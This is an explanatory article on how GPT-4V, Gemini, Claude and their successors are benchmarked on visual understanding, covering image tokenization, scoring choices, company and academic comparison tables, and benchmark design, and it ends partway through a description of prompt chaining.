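# How GPT-4V, Gemini, Claude and their successors are compared on visual understanding

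## What is compared: models that read images and the tests they take

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images, and sometimes video, as well as text. A user can give it a photograph, a scanned invoice or a graph, ask a question, and get an answer in words. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell the best-known such models. Since late 2023, these companies, university groups and outside testers have ranked the models on visual understanding, a loose term for reading text in pictures, counting and locating objects, interpreting charts and diagrams, and working out what is happening in a scene. Most of the rankings are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring them.

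### How an image reaches a language model

A language model works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. An image also has to be turned into vectors before the model can use it.

The first step is resizing. Software shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits, which for Anthropic's recent Claude models are 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 tokens in all. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers, gives these limits and also the rule for the second step, in which the software cuts the image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels, called patches. Each patch becomes one token, so an image of width w and height h costs

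⌈w / 28⌉ × ⌈h / 28⌉ tokens,

where the brackets mean rounding up. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels makes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens.

Next, the model turns each patch into a vector. A colour patch of this size holds 2,352 numbers, three for every pixel. In the vision transformer, a 2020 design that many later models follow, the model multiplies those numbers by a matrix learned in training and adds information about the patch's position in the picture. Several layers of computation then add information from the other patches to each patch's vector. A final learned step turns the results into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Companies mostly keep private how closely their commercial models follow this design. Google's *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the first Gemini models, traces their image processing to three earlier Google systems (Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI)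 but gives few details.

Finally, the image vectors join the text vectors in a single sequence. The model predicts its answer one token at a time from that whole sequence, so a question can refer to one or more pictures that came before it.

Resizing matters most to a tester, because it can destroy the detail that a question asks about. The companies' rules differ. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its newer models and multiplies the patch count by 1.2 to get the number of tokens it bills. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it shrinks the short side to 768 pixels, then counts 512-pixel tiles at 170 tokens each and adds 85. Google's *Media resolution* sets a budget of about 1,120 tokens per image for Gemini 3 and 4, which a developer can change to 280, 560 or 2,240. Applied to two common screenshot sizes at default settings, the rules give these counts:

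| Model | 1920 × 1080 screenshot | 3840 × 2160 screenshot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, before version 4.7 | 1,560 tokens, after shrinking | 1,560 tokens, after shrinking |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,691 tokens, full size | 4,784 tokens, after shrinking |
| GPT-4o | 1,105 tokens, after shrinking | 1,105 tokens, after shrinking |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,448 tokens, full size | 9,792 tokens, full size |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | about 1,120 tokens | about 1,120 tokens |

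The token counts do not measure how much detail each model receives, because a token covers a different area in each system. After resizing, a letter 12 pixels tall on the larger screenshot is under 5 pixels tall in an older Claude model and about 8 in a newer one, while in GPT-6 Astra it remains 12. A wrong answer about that letter may therefore come from resizing rather than a failure of reasoning.

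### The three families and their successors

OpenAI announced GPT-4V, its GPT-4 model with image input, on 25 September 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the model had finished training in 2022, and the company Be My Eyes had been piloting it since March 2023 to describe photographs for blind people.

Google followed in December 2023 with Gemini 1.0, which came in three sizes (Ultra, Pro and Nano). Nano was small enough to run on a phone. Google trained these models on text, images, audio and video together from the start. Claude 3 came in March 2024, also in three sizes (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku). All three take images and answer in text, and Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* presents image input as a key addition to the line.

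By December 2026, OpenAI's models had reached the GPT-6 family, which includes GPT-6 Astra, and Google's had reached Gemini 4. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported the debut of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen followed in November. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as its current models.

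### What "closed" means for a tester

These models are all closed. Their companies keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the training data private, and outsiders can use the models only through an app or a programming interface.

Google published parameter counts, the usual measure of a model's size, only for the two versions of Gemini Nano (1.8 and 3.25 billion), not for Ultra or Pro. OpenAI and Anthropic published none for GPT-4V or Claude 3. The companies described their training data only in general terms. OpenAI wrote a single sentence saying that GPT-4V was trained on text and images from the internet and licensed sources. Anthropic described a "proprietary mix" of public web pages up to August 2023, data from third parties and paid contractors, and data it generated itself.

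This secrecy limits what testers can conclude. When a model does well on a published benchmark, outsiders cannot check whether its training data contained the test questions, which is known as contamination. Google reported that it searched Gemini's training data for test questions and removed them, but nobody outside the company can repeat the search. Testers also cannot tell whether a model leads because it is larger, was trained on better data or shrinks images less.

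Testers sometimes do not know which model is answering. In *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) wanted to put text-only questions to GPT-4V but suspected that OpenAI might pass such questions to a different model, so they attached a blank white image to each one. They conceded that the image itself might have affected the answers.

Results can also depend on whether testers use a model's app, the public chat product, or its application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and collect replies. Anthropic's apps begin every conversation with a system prompt, a block of standing instructions. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company revises this prompt periodically, the revisions do not apply to the API, and some versions are not public. The difference was greater with Gemini 1.0 because Google trained separate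 variants for the app and the API, so their scores belonged, strictly speaking, to different models.

The API is the practical choice for large tests because it allows thousands of requests and control over settings such as image detail. OpenAI announced API access to GPT-4V on 6 November 2023, six weeks after the launch, according to Roboflow's *GPT-4 with Vision*. Until then, most outsiders had to use the chat window, which kept tests small.

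### One question, from prompt to score

A benchmark might include a drawing of a food web. Arrows run from grass to a grasshopper and a rabbit, from the grasshopper to a frog, from the frog to a snake, and from the snake and the rabbit to a hawk. The question is which animal would lose its only food if the frogs died out, and the options are (A) grasshopper, (B) snake, (C) rabbit and (D) hawk. The correct answer, B, is stored in a separate file that the model does not receive.

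A program called the harness runs the test. It sends the API a request containing the model's name, the drawing, the question, the options and an instruction to answer with one letter. A careful tester names a snapshot, a dated version of a model that its company promises not to change while it is available. (Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has left the date out of the name, but each name still refers to one fixed version.) According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights stay fixed, but the safety filters and other software around the model can change, which occasionally alters its behaviour slightly. Google also offers names ending in "latest", which it points at a new model with each release, so a score obtained under such a name may be impossible to reproduce a few months later.

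The model replies in text, which may be just the letter or a paragraph that ends by choosing the snake. The harness has to find the choice, compare it with the stored answer and record a 1 or a 0. This is easy with lettered options but much harder with free answers. Wu and colleagues describe a question to which GPT-4V correctly replied, in a full sentence, that the boats were sailboats. A program that required an exact match would have marked the reply wrong, because the stored answer was "sailboat".

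Accuracy is the share of items that the model gets right, so a model that answers 231 of 300 items correctly has an accuracy of 77%. Accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. (OpenAI used five options in some of its own GPT-4V tests, where chance was 20%.) On four-option questions, a model that can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest will score about k + (1 − k)/4. By this formula, a score of 77% corresponds to being able to answer roughly 69% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 30% to fewer than 7%.

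The food-web question, as described, is zero-shot because its prompt contains no worked examples. A few-shot prompt begins with a few solved examples. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4V three pictures, each with a question and a one-word answer, then a fourth picture with the question "Is the tape green?" They stopped at three examples because GPT-4V accepted at most four images at the time. On 20 questions from GQA, a benchmark about everyday scenes, correct answers rose from 11 with zero-shot prompts to 16 with few-shot prompts. Some of the gain may come from fewer refusals rather than better vision, since GPT-4V had refused four of the zero-shot questions because they touched on people's identity or appearance. The sample is also small, so each question is worth five percentage points.

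The tester can also let the model write out its reasoning before it answers, which is called chain-of-thought. For the food web, the model might list what each animal eats before choosing a letter. The tester must also decide how many attempts to allow. Pass@1 is the share of items answered correctly in a single attempt. With Maj@32, the model answers each question 32 times, and only its most frequent answer counts.

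These choices can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models. Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus on GPQA Diamond, a text-only set of difficult science questions, and allowed chain-of-thought throughout. The model scored 50.4% zero-shot, 53.3% with five examples, and 59.5% with five examples and Maj@32. Changing the procedure alone raised the score by nine points. Anthropic averaged each figure over ten runs because single runs varied so much.

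### Who publishes comparisons

The companies publish the most widely read comparisons, usually on the day a model comes out. They have a product to sell, and they choose which tests to include. They also have access that nobody else has, including to their unreleased models. They often don't test rival models themselves. In the Claude 3 report, Anthropic took most of the GPT-4 and Gemini scores from OpenAI's and Google's reports, so scores listed side by side can come from different procedures.

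Firms that build on these models, or compete with them, also run tests. Roboflow, which sells tools for making specialist computer-vision models, tested GPT-4V and found that it read text and answered questions well but could not draw accurate boxes around objects. Roboflow concluded that GPT-4V could not replace purpose-built vision models. That may well have been right, but the conclusion also suited Roboflow's business.

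Academic groups usually have no model to sell, and they tend to publish their questions and methods, so others can check the work. But they have subtler incentives. A surprising failure makes a better paper than a routine success, and researchers who build a benchmark gain when it proves hard and others adopt it. They are also short of money and time, which limits the size of their tests. The Wu study, from the Harbin Institute of Technology, used 656 items in all, and often only 10 or 20 per task.

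Independent evaluators, such as the research group Epoch AI, test many companies' models with the same procedure and keep the results up to date. There is reason to trust them because their standing depends on a reputation for fairness, but they still rely on the companies for access and on funders.

Voting sites rank models by which replies visitors prefer. On Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and became the best known of these sites, a visitor sends one prompt to two unnamed models and picks the better reply. Voting sites need traffic and a continuing supply of models from companies, so they have an interest in staying on good terms with the companies they rank. The voters have no stake in the outcome, but they don't have to check whether the reply they prefer is correct.

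## The first comparisons of GPT-4V, Gemini and Claude, 2023 and 2024

Google released Gemini in December 2023, and Anthropic released new Claude models in March 2024. Each company published a table comparing its models with GPT-4V on image tests. Two academic groups also published comparisons of GPT-4V and Gemini in December 2023. The four comparisons disagree on which model was best, and much of the disagreement comes from how the tests were set up.

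### OpenAI's scores from March 2023

Many of the GPT-4V scores in the company tables date from March 2023, when OpenAI announced GPT-4. OpenAI offered them as a preview on "a narrow suite of standard academic vision benchmarks". Outsiders could not check them because image input was not yet public. According to a copy of the table published by the data-labelling software company Labelbox, GPT-4 scored 78.5% on ChartQA (questions about charts), 78.2% on AI2D (science diagrams), 78.0% on TextVQA (text in photographs) and 77.2% on VQAv2 (everyday photographs).

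OpenAI gave the model extra help on one benchmark by putting four worked examples in the prompt, using chain-of-thought, and tuning the prompt's wording on a separate set of questions. The benchmark was evidently ChartQA, since Google later labelled that score as the one with four examples and chain-of-thought.

The same figures reappeared under the name GPT-4V in Google's table nine months later, and two of them in Anthropic's table a year later.

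### The two company tables

Google reported scores on eight benchmarks of image questions. Anthropic reported scores on five of these, leaving out TextVQA, VQAv2 and InfographicVQA. The five were ChartQA, AI2D, MMMU (questions about images that require college-level knowledge), DocVQA (questions about scanned documents) and MathVista (math questions about images, drawn from 28 older datasets and three new ones).

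The table below compares the two reports. "Copied" means the company took the score from someone else's publication instead of running the test itself. Scores are percentages and zero-shot unless a cell gives other conditions.

| Benchmark | Google's report: GPT-4V | Google's report: Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Anthropic's report: GPT-4V | Anthropic's report: Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Anthropic's report: Claude 3 Opus |
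|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 56.8, copied | 59.4 (62.4 with Maj@32) | 56.8, copied | 59.4, copied | 59.4 |
| DocVQA | 88.4, copied | 90.9 | 88.4, copied | 90.9, copied | 89.3 |
| ChartQA | 78.5, copied; four examples, chain-of-thought | 80.8 | 78.5, copied; four examples, chain-of-thought | 80.8, copied | 80.8, chain-of-thought |
| MathVista | 49.9, copied | 53.0 | 49.9, copied | 53.0, copied | 50.5, chain-of-thought |
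| AI2D | 78.2, copied | 79.5 | 78.2, copied | 79.5, copied | 88.1 |

Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4V on all five benchmarks, by 1.3 to 3.1 points with MMMU scored on a single attempt. Claude 3 Opus also beat GPT-4V on them all. Against Gemini Ultra, Opus won only on AI2D, tied on MMMU and ChartQA, and lost on DocVQA and MathVista.

Opus led Gemini Ultra by 8.6 points on AI2D, by far the largest gap between the two models, though Anthropic had enlarged some of the images, which it said added three to four points. Anthropic also reported two different sets of AI2D scores in the same document. The table gives 88.1% for Opus, 88.7% for the mid-sized Sonnet and 86.7% for the small Haiku, while the text gives 88.3%, 89.2% and 80.6%. The six-point difference for Haiku is too large to be rounding, and Anthropic did not explain it.

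Anthropic's scores for its smaller models also help in judging what small gaps between companies mean. On MMMU and MathVista, the three Claude models finished in order of size, with Opus first and Haiku last. On ChartQA, the order was reversed, with Haiku at 81.7%, Sonnet at 81.1% and Opus at 80.8%. On DocVQA, all three were within 0.7 points of one another. Since Haiku beat Opus by almost a point on ChartQA, a lead of a point or two over a rival on that test is weak evidence of better vision.

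### What Google's headlines rested on

Early in its Gemini report, Google wrote that Gemini Ultra had achieved new state-of-the-art (best published) results on "9 of 9 image understanding benchmarks". In Google's own image table, however, its earlier model PaLI-X scored higher on two of them, with 81.4% on AI2D against Gemini Ultra's 79.5%, and 86.1% on VQAv2 against 77.8%. Google rightly noted that PaLI-X had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on questions from both benchmarks, which made the comparison with a zero-shot score unequal. But the claim of nine out of nine holds only if such fine-tuned models are left out, and Google did not mention that condition in the sentence making the claim.

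Google wrote that Gemini Ultra scored 62.4% on MMMU and beat the previous best model, GPT-4V at 56.8%, "by more than 5 percentage points". But the 62.4% was a Maj@32 score, a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4V had answered each question once. With one answer per question (pass@1), Gemini Ultra scored 59.4%. That reduces its lead from 5.6 points to 2.6, which may not exceed sampling error.

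Google printed both figures in the report's image table and labelled them. The launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023), used the lower figure of 59.4%, so it and the report's introduction gave different scores for the same model on the same test.

Majority voting is a legitimate way to use a model, since it can remove errors that the model makes only occasionally, and a user willing to pay for 32 answers gets the benefit. But GPT-4V might also have gained from it, and Google gave no Maj@32 score for GPT-4V. On the available evidence, the like-for-like lead was 2.6 points.

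Most people also could not use Gemini Ultra in December 2023. Google was still running safety checks on it and offered early access only to selected customers, developers and other partners, with a wider release planned for 2024. Developers got the smaller Gemini Pro on 13 December, so Pro's results were more useful than Ultra's to a developer choosing between Google and OpenAI that month. In Google's own table, Gemini Pro scored lower than GPT-4V on seven of the eight benchmarks and was ahead by 0.1 points on the eighth, InfographicVQA.

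### Equal totals on MMMU, different strengths

MMMU covers six disciplines, and Google and Anthropic both published separate scores for each. Here they are in one table:

| Discipline | GPT-4V | Gemini Ultra, pass@1 | Gemini Ultra, Maj@32 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 65.8 | 70.0 | 74.2 | 67.5 |
| Business | 59.3 | 56.7 | 62.7 | 67.2 |
| Science | 54.7 | 48.0 | 49.3 | 48.9 |
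| Health and medicine | 64.7 | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.1 |
| Humanities and social science | 72.5 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 70.0 |
| Technology and engineering | 36.7 | 47.1 | 53.0 | 50.6 |
| Overall | 56.8 | 59.4 | 62.4 | 59.4 |

Google stated that Gemini Ultra, again scored with Maj@32, beat the previous best result in five of the six disciplines. At pass@1, it led GPT-4V in four, because its business score fell from 62.7% to 56.7%, below GPT-4V's 59.3%.

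Anthropic listed MMMU among the tests on which Claude 3 Opus achieved state-of-the-art results, but Opus's 59.4% only equalled Gemini Ultra's pass@1 score. Anthropic's table left out Gemini Ultra's higher score of 62.4%, which used multiple attempts per question. Google and Anthropic each chose the Gemini score that suited its own claim, but Anthropic's comparison was fairer because both models' scores came from single attempts.

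Opus and Gemini Ultra tied overall, but their scores differed widely in some subjects. Opus was 10.5 points ahead in business and 3.5 in technology and engineering. Gemini Ultra was 8.3 points ahead in the humanities and social science, 6.2 in health and medicine and 2.5 in art and design. In science, they were less than a point apart, and both were well behind GPT-4V.

Much of GPT-4V's overall deficit came from technology and engineering, where it scored only 36.7%. The simple average of the other five disciplines is 64.1% for Gemini Ultra at pass@1, 63.4% for GPT-4V and 62.9% for Claude 3 Opus. With one discipline removed, Gemini's lead nearly disappears and Opus falls behind GPT-4V. That doesn't make the official total wrong, since engineering diagrams are a reasonable thing to test. But the total depends heavily on how many engineering questions the benchmark's designers chose to include.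 Someone who mainly wanted help with science questions had some reason to prefer GPT-4V, the model with the lowest total. (The discipline scores rest on fewer questions than the total, so they are also less certain.)

### Copied scores and unequal prompts

Neither Google nor Anthropic reported testing a rival's model on any of the five image benchmarks that appear in both companies' tables. Google tested GPT-4 through the API on several text benchmarks in November 2023, but relied on published results for images. OpenAI had opened API access to GPT-4V only a month before Gemini's launch, so Google had little time to test it.

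The copied GPT-4V scores for ChartQA and AI2D came from OpenAI's own tests, and those for MMMU and MathVista came from the researchers who built those benchmarks. Unless it stated otherwise, Anthropic credited the GPT-4V scores it reported to the GPT-4V system card, a safety document. But the ChartQA and AI2D scores it gave for GPT-4V match those OpenAI had published with GPT-4 six months before the card appeared.

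Copying published scores has some advantages. A company wants its own model to do well, so a score published by OpenAI is unlikely to understate GPT-4V's ability, whereas Google might have tested GPT-4V carelessly. Copying also saves readers from reconciling several scores for one model. But copied scores can be out of date, and the test conditions can differ between models. By March 2024, some of the GPT-4V figures were a year old. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that researchers had reported higher text scores for a newer version of GPT-4, but its image table had no such note.

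The test conditions on ChartQA differed widely. GPT-4V received four worked examples and used chain-of-thought, while Claude 3 Opus used chain-of-thought without examples. Gemini Ultra received no examples and probably didn't write out its reasoning, because Google instructed its models to give short answers in zero-shot tests. Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4V by 2.3 points despite these disadvantages, so Google may have understated its model's lead on this test. The tie at 80.8% between Gemini Ultra and Opus is harder to interpret, because Opus used chain-of-thought and Gemini apparently did not.

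The MathVista scores came from three different procedures. *MathVista* (2023) tested GPT-4V by hand through a chatbot interface. Google tested the API version of Gemini with the benchmark's evaluation script. Anthropic let Claude use chain-of-thought. Claude Opus scored 0.6 points higher than GPT-4V, a gap small enough that the differences in procedure could easily explain it.

### A hundred figures of examples, and one benchmark

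The two academic comparisons were meant to go beyond the companies' own numbers. Both tested Gemini Pro because Ultra was not available, and neither included Claude 3, which had not yet been released.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues compared Gemini Pro, GPT-4V and Sphinx, a smaller open model, in *A Challenger to GPT-4V?* (2023). They collected examples in four areas: basic perception, harder reasoning, traditional computer-vision tasks such as finding objects, and expert work such as reading medical images. To reduce the risk that the models had seen the material in training, they wrote all the questions themselves, made drawings, took photographs and looked for internet images dated after November 2023. They also used some images from existing datasets. The paper shows the examples in 105 figures, with the models' answers marked right or wrong.

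None of the three models could name the person to the left of Michael Jordan in a photograph of basketball players. After seeing two examples that explained "left-hand", only GPT-4V learned what the term meant. When asked to find five differences between two pictures that had only three, both GPT-4V and Gemini invented differences to reach five. In an optical illusion, a pattern of stripes made two equally bright pears look different. Gemini correctly called them equal, while GPT-4V said they differed, as many people do. Both models sometimes gave opposite answers when the researchers reworded a question.

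Fu and colleagues concluded that Gemini Pro was a strong challenger to GPT-4V, with roughly comparable reasoning. GPT-4V was more accurate on cluttered scenes, and Gemini showed broader knowledge on some specialised tasks.

They then ran all three models on MME, a benchmark of 14 subtasks on which every answer is yes or no. (Fu had also led the work on MME, and at least three of the paper's other authors had helped build Sphinx.) Each image comes with two questions, one whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. The score for a subtask is

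score = accuracy + accuracy+,

where accuracy is the percentage of questions answered correctly and accuracy+ is the percentage of images for which both answers are correct. A perfect model gets 200 points on each subtask, or 2,800 in all. Random guessing gives 50 + 25 = 75 points per subtask.

Gemini Pro came first with 1,933.4 points out of a possible 2,800, GPT-4V second with 1,926.6 and Sphinx third with 1,870.2.

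That order depended on one subtask, identifying celebrities. GPT-4V scored zero on it, against 147.4 for Gemini and 177.9 for Sphinx. Fu and colleagues explained that GPT-4V had refused to give information about real people. OpenAI had trained it to do so for privacy reasons, and in the company's internal tests the model refused requests to identify people more than 98% of the time. The zero therefore reflects this policy, and it is lower than the 75 points expected from random guessing.

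Removing the celebrity subtask changes the result:

| Model | All 14 subtasks | Without celebrities | With 75 points for celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 1,933.4 | 1,786.0 | 1,861.0 |
| GPT-4V | 1,926.6 | 1,926.6 | 2,001.6 |
| Sphinx | 1,870.2 | 1,692.3 | 1,767.3 |

GPT-4V wins by about 141 points on the 13 remaining subtasks. It would still have won by 68 if it had received the 75 points for guessing on the celebrity subtask and Gemini had kept its full score there. The total was misleading as a measure of perception and reasoning, which MME is supposed to test. Fu and colleagues disclosed the zero but still described Gemini as having the highest overall performance. There is a case for counting the refusals, because GPT-4V doesn't help a user who wants to know who is in a photograph.

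The other subtasks are more useful than the total. On the relative position of objects, GPT-4V scored 95 and Gemini 90, not far above the 75 expected from guessing, while Sphinx scored 153.3. The two low scores are consistent with the trouble GPT-4V and Gemini had with left and right in the examples. Fu and colleagues suspected that Sphinx did well on perception because many of MME's images came from public datasets similar to Sphinx's training data. GPT-4V scored much higher than Gemini on reasoning about code (170 against 85) and calculation (130 against 77.5), but much lower on translation (75 against 145).

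### Old answers from GPT-4V, new ones from Gemini

Qi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Gemini vs GPT-4V*, relied almost entirely on examples and calculated no overall score. For the main comparison, they reused the images, prompts and GPT-4V answers from an earlier study by Microsoft researchers, and gave the same images and prompts to Gemini Pro.

This design saved work but biased the comparison in GPT-4V's favor. The Microsoft researchers had chosen their examples to explore what GPT-4V could do and had written the prompts for it. They also had some connection to OpenAI, which calls them "our colleagues at Microsoft" in *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023). On the other hand, Qi and colleagues adjusted some prompts when Gemini responded badly to the originals, so Gemini got second chances that GPT-4V did not get in their study.

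Gemini could also take only one image at a time and did not remember earlier ones. When a task needed several pictures, Qi and colleagues joined them into one, which could leave less detail in each. They attributed many of Gemini's weaker results to this restriction, including those on ordering video frames and navigating computer screens. These limits were a disadvantage for users in December 2023, but they are weak evidence of how well the model understood a single image.

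GPT-4V and Gemini were closer on single images. Both named most landmarks, dishes and logos correctly, although Gemini mistook the Manhattan Bridge for the Brooklyn Bridge. Both misread a car's speedometer. Gemini copied a sales table without errors, while GPT-4V got some numbers wrong. GPT-4V did better on visual puzzles and mathematical problems. Overall, Qi and colleagues rated GPT-4V slightly stronger.

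The two papers disagree about style. Fu and colleagues found GPT-4V's answers detailed and Gemini's concise, while Qi and colleagues found the reverse. The Decoder noted this conflict in *Google's Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V compete in visual capabilities*. The papers used different prompts and GPT-4V answers from different times. They may also have accessed Gemini differently. Qi and colleagues describe a Gemini that replied with pictures and web links and accepted YouTube links, which sounds like Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. But Google announced in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* that Gemini Pro in Bard would handle only text prompts at first, with other kinds of input to follow. If Qi and colleagues did use Bard, another Google system may have handled some of the images.

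Hand-picked examples can show that a model is able to do something, or that it can fail in a particular way. One invented difference in a spot-the-difference puzzle is enough to show that a model may accept a false premise. Examples are much worse at showing how often a model succeeds or fails, or which model does so more often. Qi and colleagues judged Gemini weaker at counting on the basis of three pictures of fruit. If two models both count correctly 80% of the time, they will get the same number right on three pictures only about 42% of the time, so one will usually look better by luck alone. A researcher who picks interesting cases will also collect more surprising failures than a user would normally meet.

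A later test found a clearer gap on a single task. In *Gemini Pro Defeated by GPT-4V*, Lee, Shi and colleagues (2025) had both models score students' drawings of scientific ideas against a written marking guide, and GPT-4V was significantly more accurate. The task also required reading and applying the guide, so the result doesn't settle which model was better at vision in general. But it was better evidence than either of the December papers for a school that wanted drawings marked.

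## Choosing the tests

Whoever chooses the test has some influence over which model wins. In Anthropic's table of March 2024, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4V on ChartQA by 2.3 points. Three months later, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested both models on more complicated charts, and GPT-4V scored 37.1% to Claude 3 Opus's 30.2%. The models were prompted differently for the ChartQA scores, which may explain part of the reversal, but the charts and questions were also very different.

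Answering a question about an image requires perception, relevant knowledge and reasoning. Each benchmark tests a different mix of these abilities. Most benchmarks produce a single score, so a model's strength in one ability can hide its weakness in another.

### College-exam questions

For *MMMU*, Yue, Ni and colleagues had about 50 college students collect 11,550 questions from textbooks, lecture materials and websites. The questions cover 30 subjects, and 94% are multiple choice. One question shows three MRI scans of a patient's breasts and offers four explanations for an abnormality on the left side: an imaging artifact, a hematoma, fat necrosis or a silicone granuloma. The model has to spot the abnormality, know what each of the four looks like on such scans and rule out three of them.

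The researchers examined 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers and attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. One question showed three ways of handling oxygen masks on a plane with a small child, and the model had to pick the one that reconciled self-interest with concern for others. GPT-4V stated the principle correctly but picked the wrong picture.

A model with broad knowledge can do well on MMMU even if it interprets images poorly. For example, one question shows the five stages by which a virus infects a bacterium and offers four ways of labelling them. Anyone who has memorised the usual order can guess the answer without looking at the diagram.

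In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) made MMMU harder. They removed questions that models could answer from the text alone and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They also presented each of the remaining 1,730 questions in two formats, one with the text and image separate and one with the whole question inside a screenshot or photo. The final score is the average of the two formats.

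GPT-4o scored 64.7% with the original options, 54.0% with the longer list and 49.7% when it had to read the question from the picture. Fewer lucky guesses explain a little over half of the first drop, since the chance of guessing correctly fell from about 25% to 13%. By the guessing formula given earlier, the share of questions that GPT-4o could answer without guessing also fell, from 53% to 47%, presumably because the additional wrong options misled it. GPT-4o had written those options, and Claude 3.5 had filtered them before people checked them. Both models were also ranked on the finished test, and it's hard to say whether their role in making it helped or hurt them.

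### Documents and charts

*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) uses pages from an archive of tobacco, food, drug, fossil-fuel and chemical industry documents, mostly from 1960 to 2000. Remote workers wrote 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images and copied the answers word for word from the page. One question asks for the ZIP code on a letter, and the answer is 80202.

DocVQA almost entirely tests whether a model can read text and find the right place on a page. For 87% of the test questions, the answer appears as an unbroken string in the output of ordinary text-recognition software. A model could therefore score well without being able to add up the columns of an invoice.

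Chart questions usually need more reasoning. *ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) includes 9,608 questions that crowdworkers wrote about 4,804 charts from four websites, including Statista and the Pew Research Center. One asks, about a line chart of public opinion, in which year people disagreed most about Brazil's economy, so the model has to compare the gap between two lines in every year. In a sample of 300 of these questions, 76% needed several steps of this kind.

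People wrote only half of the questions in the ChartQA test set. A language model generated the other half from written summaries of the charts, and the researchers kept a generated question only if its answer appeared in the chart's data. Most of these answers are values or labels, so a model that reads labels accurately but calculates badly can get many of them right.

Wang and colleagues built their test, CharXiv, from 2,323 charts that graduate students picked by hand from scientific preprints, aiming for variety. Each chart has one reasoning question and four simpler ones about its basic elements. One of the simpler questions asks for the number of labelled tick marks on the axes. People answered it correctly 93% of the time, GPT-4o 60% and the best open model 6%. The questions require no scientific knowledge, so a model could do well on CharXiv without understanding what the charts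 were about.

Later chart tests have gone further. *ChartQAPro* (2025) adds dashboards, infographics, hypothetical questions, and claims to check against a chart.

### Mathematics with figures

*MathVista* has 6,141 questions. Most come from older datasets on geometry, charts, textbook science and everyday pictures. The other 736 are new and cover puzzle figures, graphs of functions and illustrations from academic papers. One of the new questions shows a graph and asks whether the derivative is larger at one point than at another. To answer it, a model has to know what a derivative is, read the slope of the curve at both points and compare them.

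Good reasoning can make up for weak sight on this test. In 2023, the researchers gave the text-only version of GPT-4 a written description of each image and any text that software could extract from it, and let it write short programs to do the calculations. It scored 33.9%. Google's Bard, which received the images themselves, scored 34.8%. (The descriptions had come from Bard, so GPT-4 was getting its view of the images second-hand.)

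### Basic perception

Some researchers have tried to design tests of sight that require as little knowledge and reasoning as possible. *BLINK* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) turns 14 classic computer-vision tasks into 3,807 multiple-choice questions, most of which a person can answer at a glance. One task marks two points in a photograph and asks which is closer to the camera. People scored 95.7% on average, GPT-4V 51.3% and Gemini 45.7%, while random guessing would score about 38%.

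The pictures in BlindTest are simpler still. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues wrote software to draw several thousand images of lines, circles, squares and letters for its seven tasks (*Vision language models are blind*, 2024). In one task, a red oval surrounds a single letter of a long word, and the model must name the letter. In another, the model counts how many times two lines cross. Average scores were 77.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 58.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50.2% for GPT-4o and 45.7% for Claude 3 Sonnet, compared with 24% for random guessing.

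Most models did much better when the researchers moved the shapes further apart. The problem seemed to arise after the first stage of image processing. In two small open models, the researchers could recover the answers to two of the tasks from the image vectors with at least 99% accuracy, but the language model failed to use that information.

BabyVision, from 2026, is a set of 388 visual puzzles that depend as little as possible on language, such as following one line through a tangle. A high score on any of these three tests is good evidence of basic sight. It is very weak evidence that a model can interpret an X-ray, because a model could achieve it with almost no knowledge and only simple reasoning.

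### Puzzles built to defeat current models

ZeroBench, from 2025, has 100 questions designed to be impossible for the models of the day. All 20 models tested scored zero. A typical question requires careful looking and several steps of reasoning, and a mistake at any step makes the answer wrong. A model that is weak at either will struggle to score well, but you can't tell from a wrong answer which ability was missing.

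A test cannot rank models that all score zero on it. It becomes useful for comparison once some models start to succeed, but even then each question is worth a full percentage point.

### Detection, segmentation and depth as text tasks

The tests above all require short answers in words. They don't measure whether a model can trace an object's exact outline, and they don't allow a comparison with specialist models, which are built for one vision task and often output boxes or maps instead of words. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran, Garjani and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make that comparison. The team, mostly from EPFL in Switzerland, tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so the results describe that generation, although the paper appeared at a 2026 conference.

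Their method is called prompt chaining. It breaks a task into many small questions that a model can answer in text, and then software assembles the answers:

- For object detection, the model first lists the objects in the picture. The software then divides the picture into a grid and asks, for each cell, whether any part of a given object is in it. It discards the empty cells and repeats the process on what remains until it has a tight box.
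- For segmentation, which means labelling every pixel, the software groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture into patches called superpixels. The model sees each superpixel close up, with some of its surroundings and within the whole image, and names what it belongs to.
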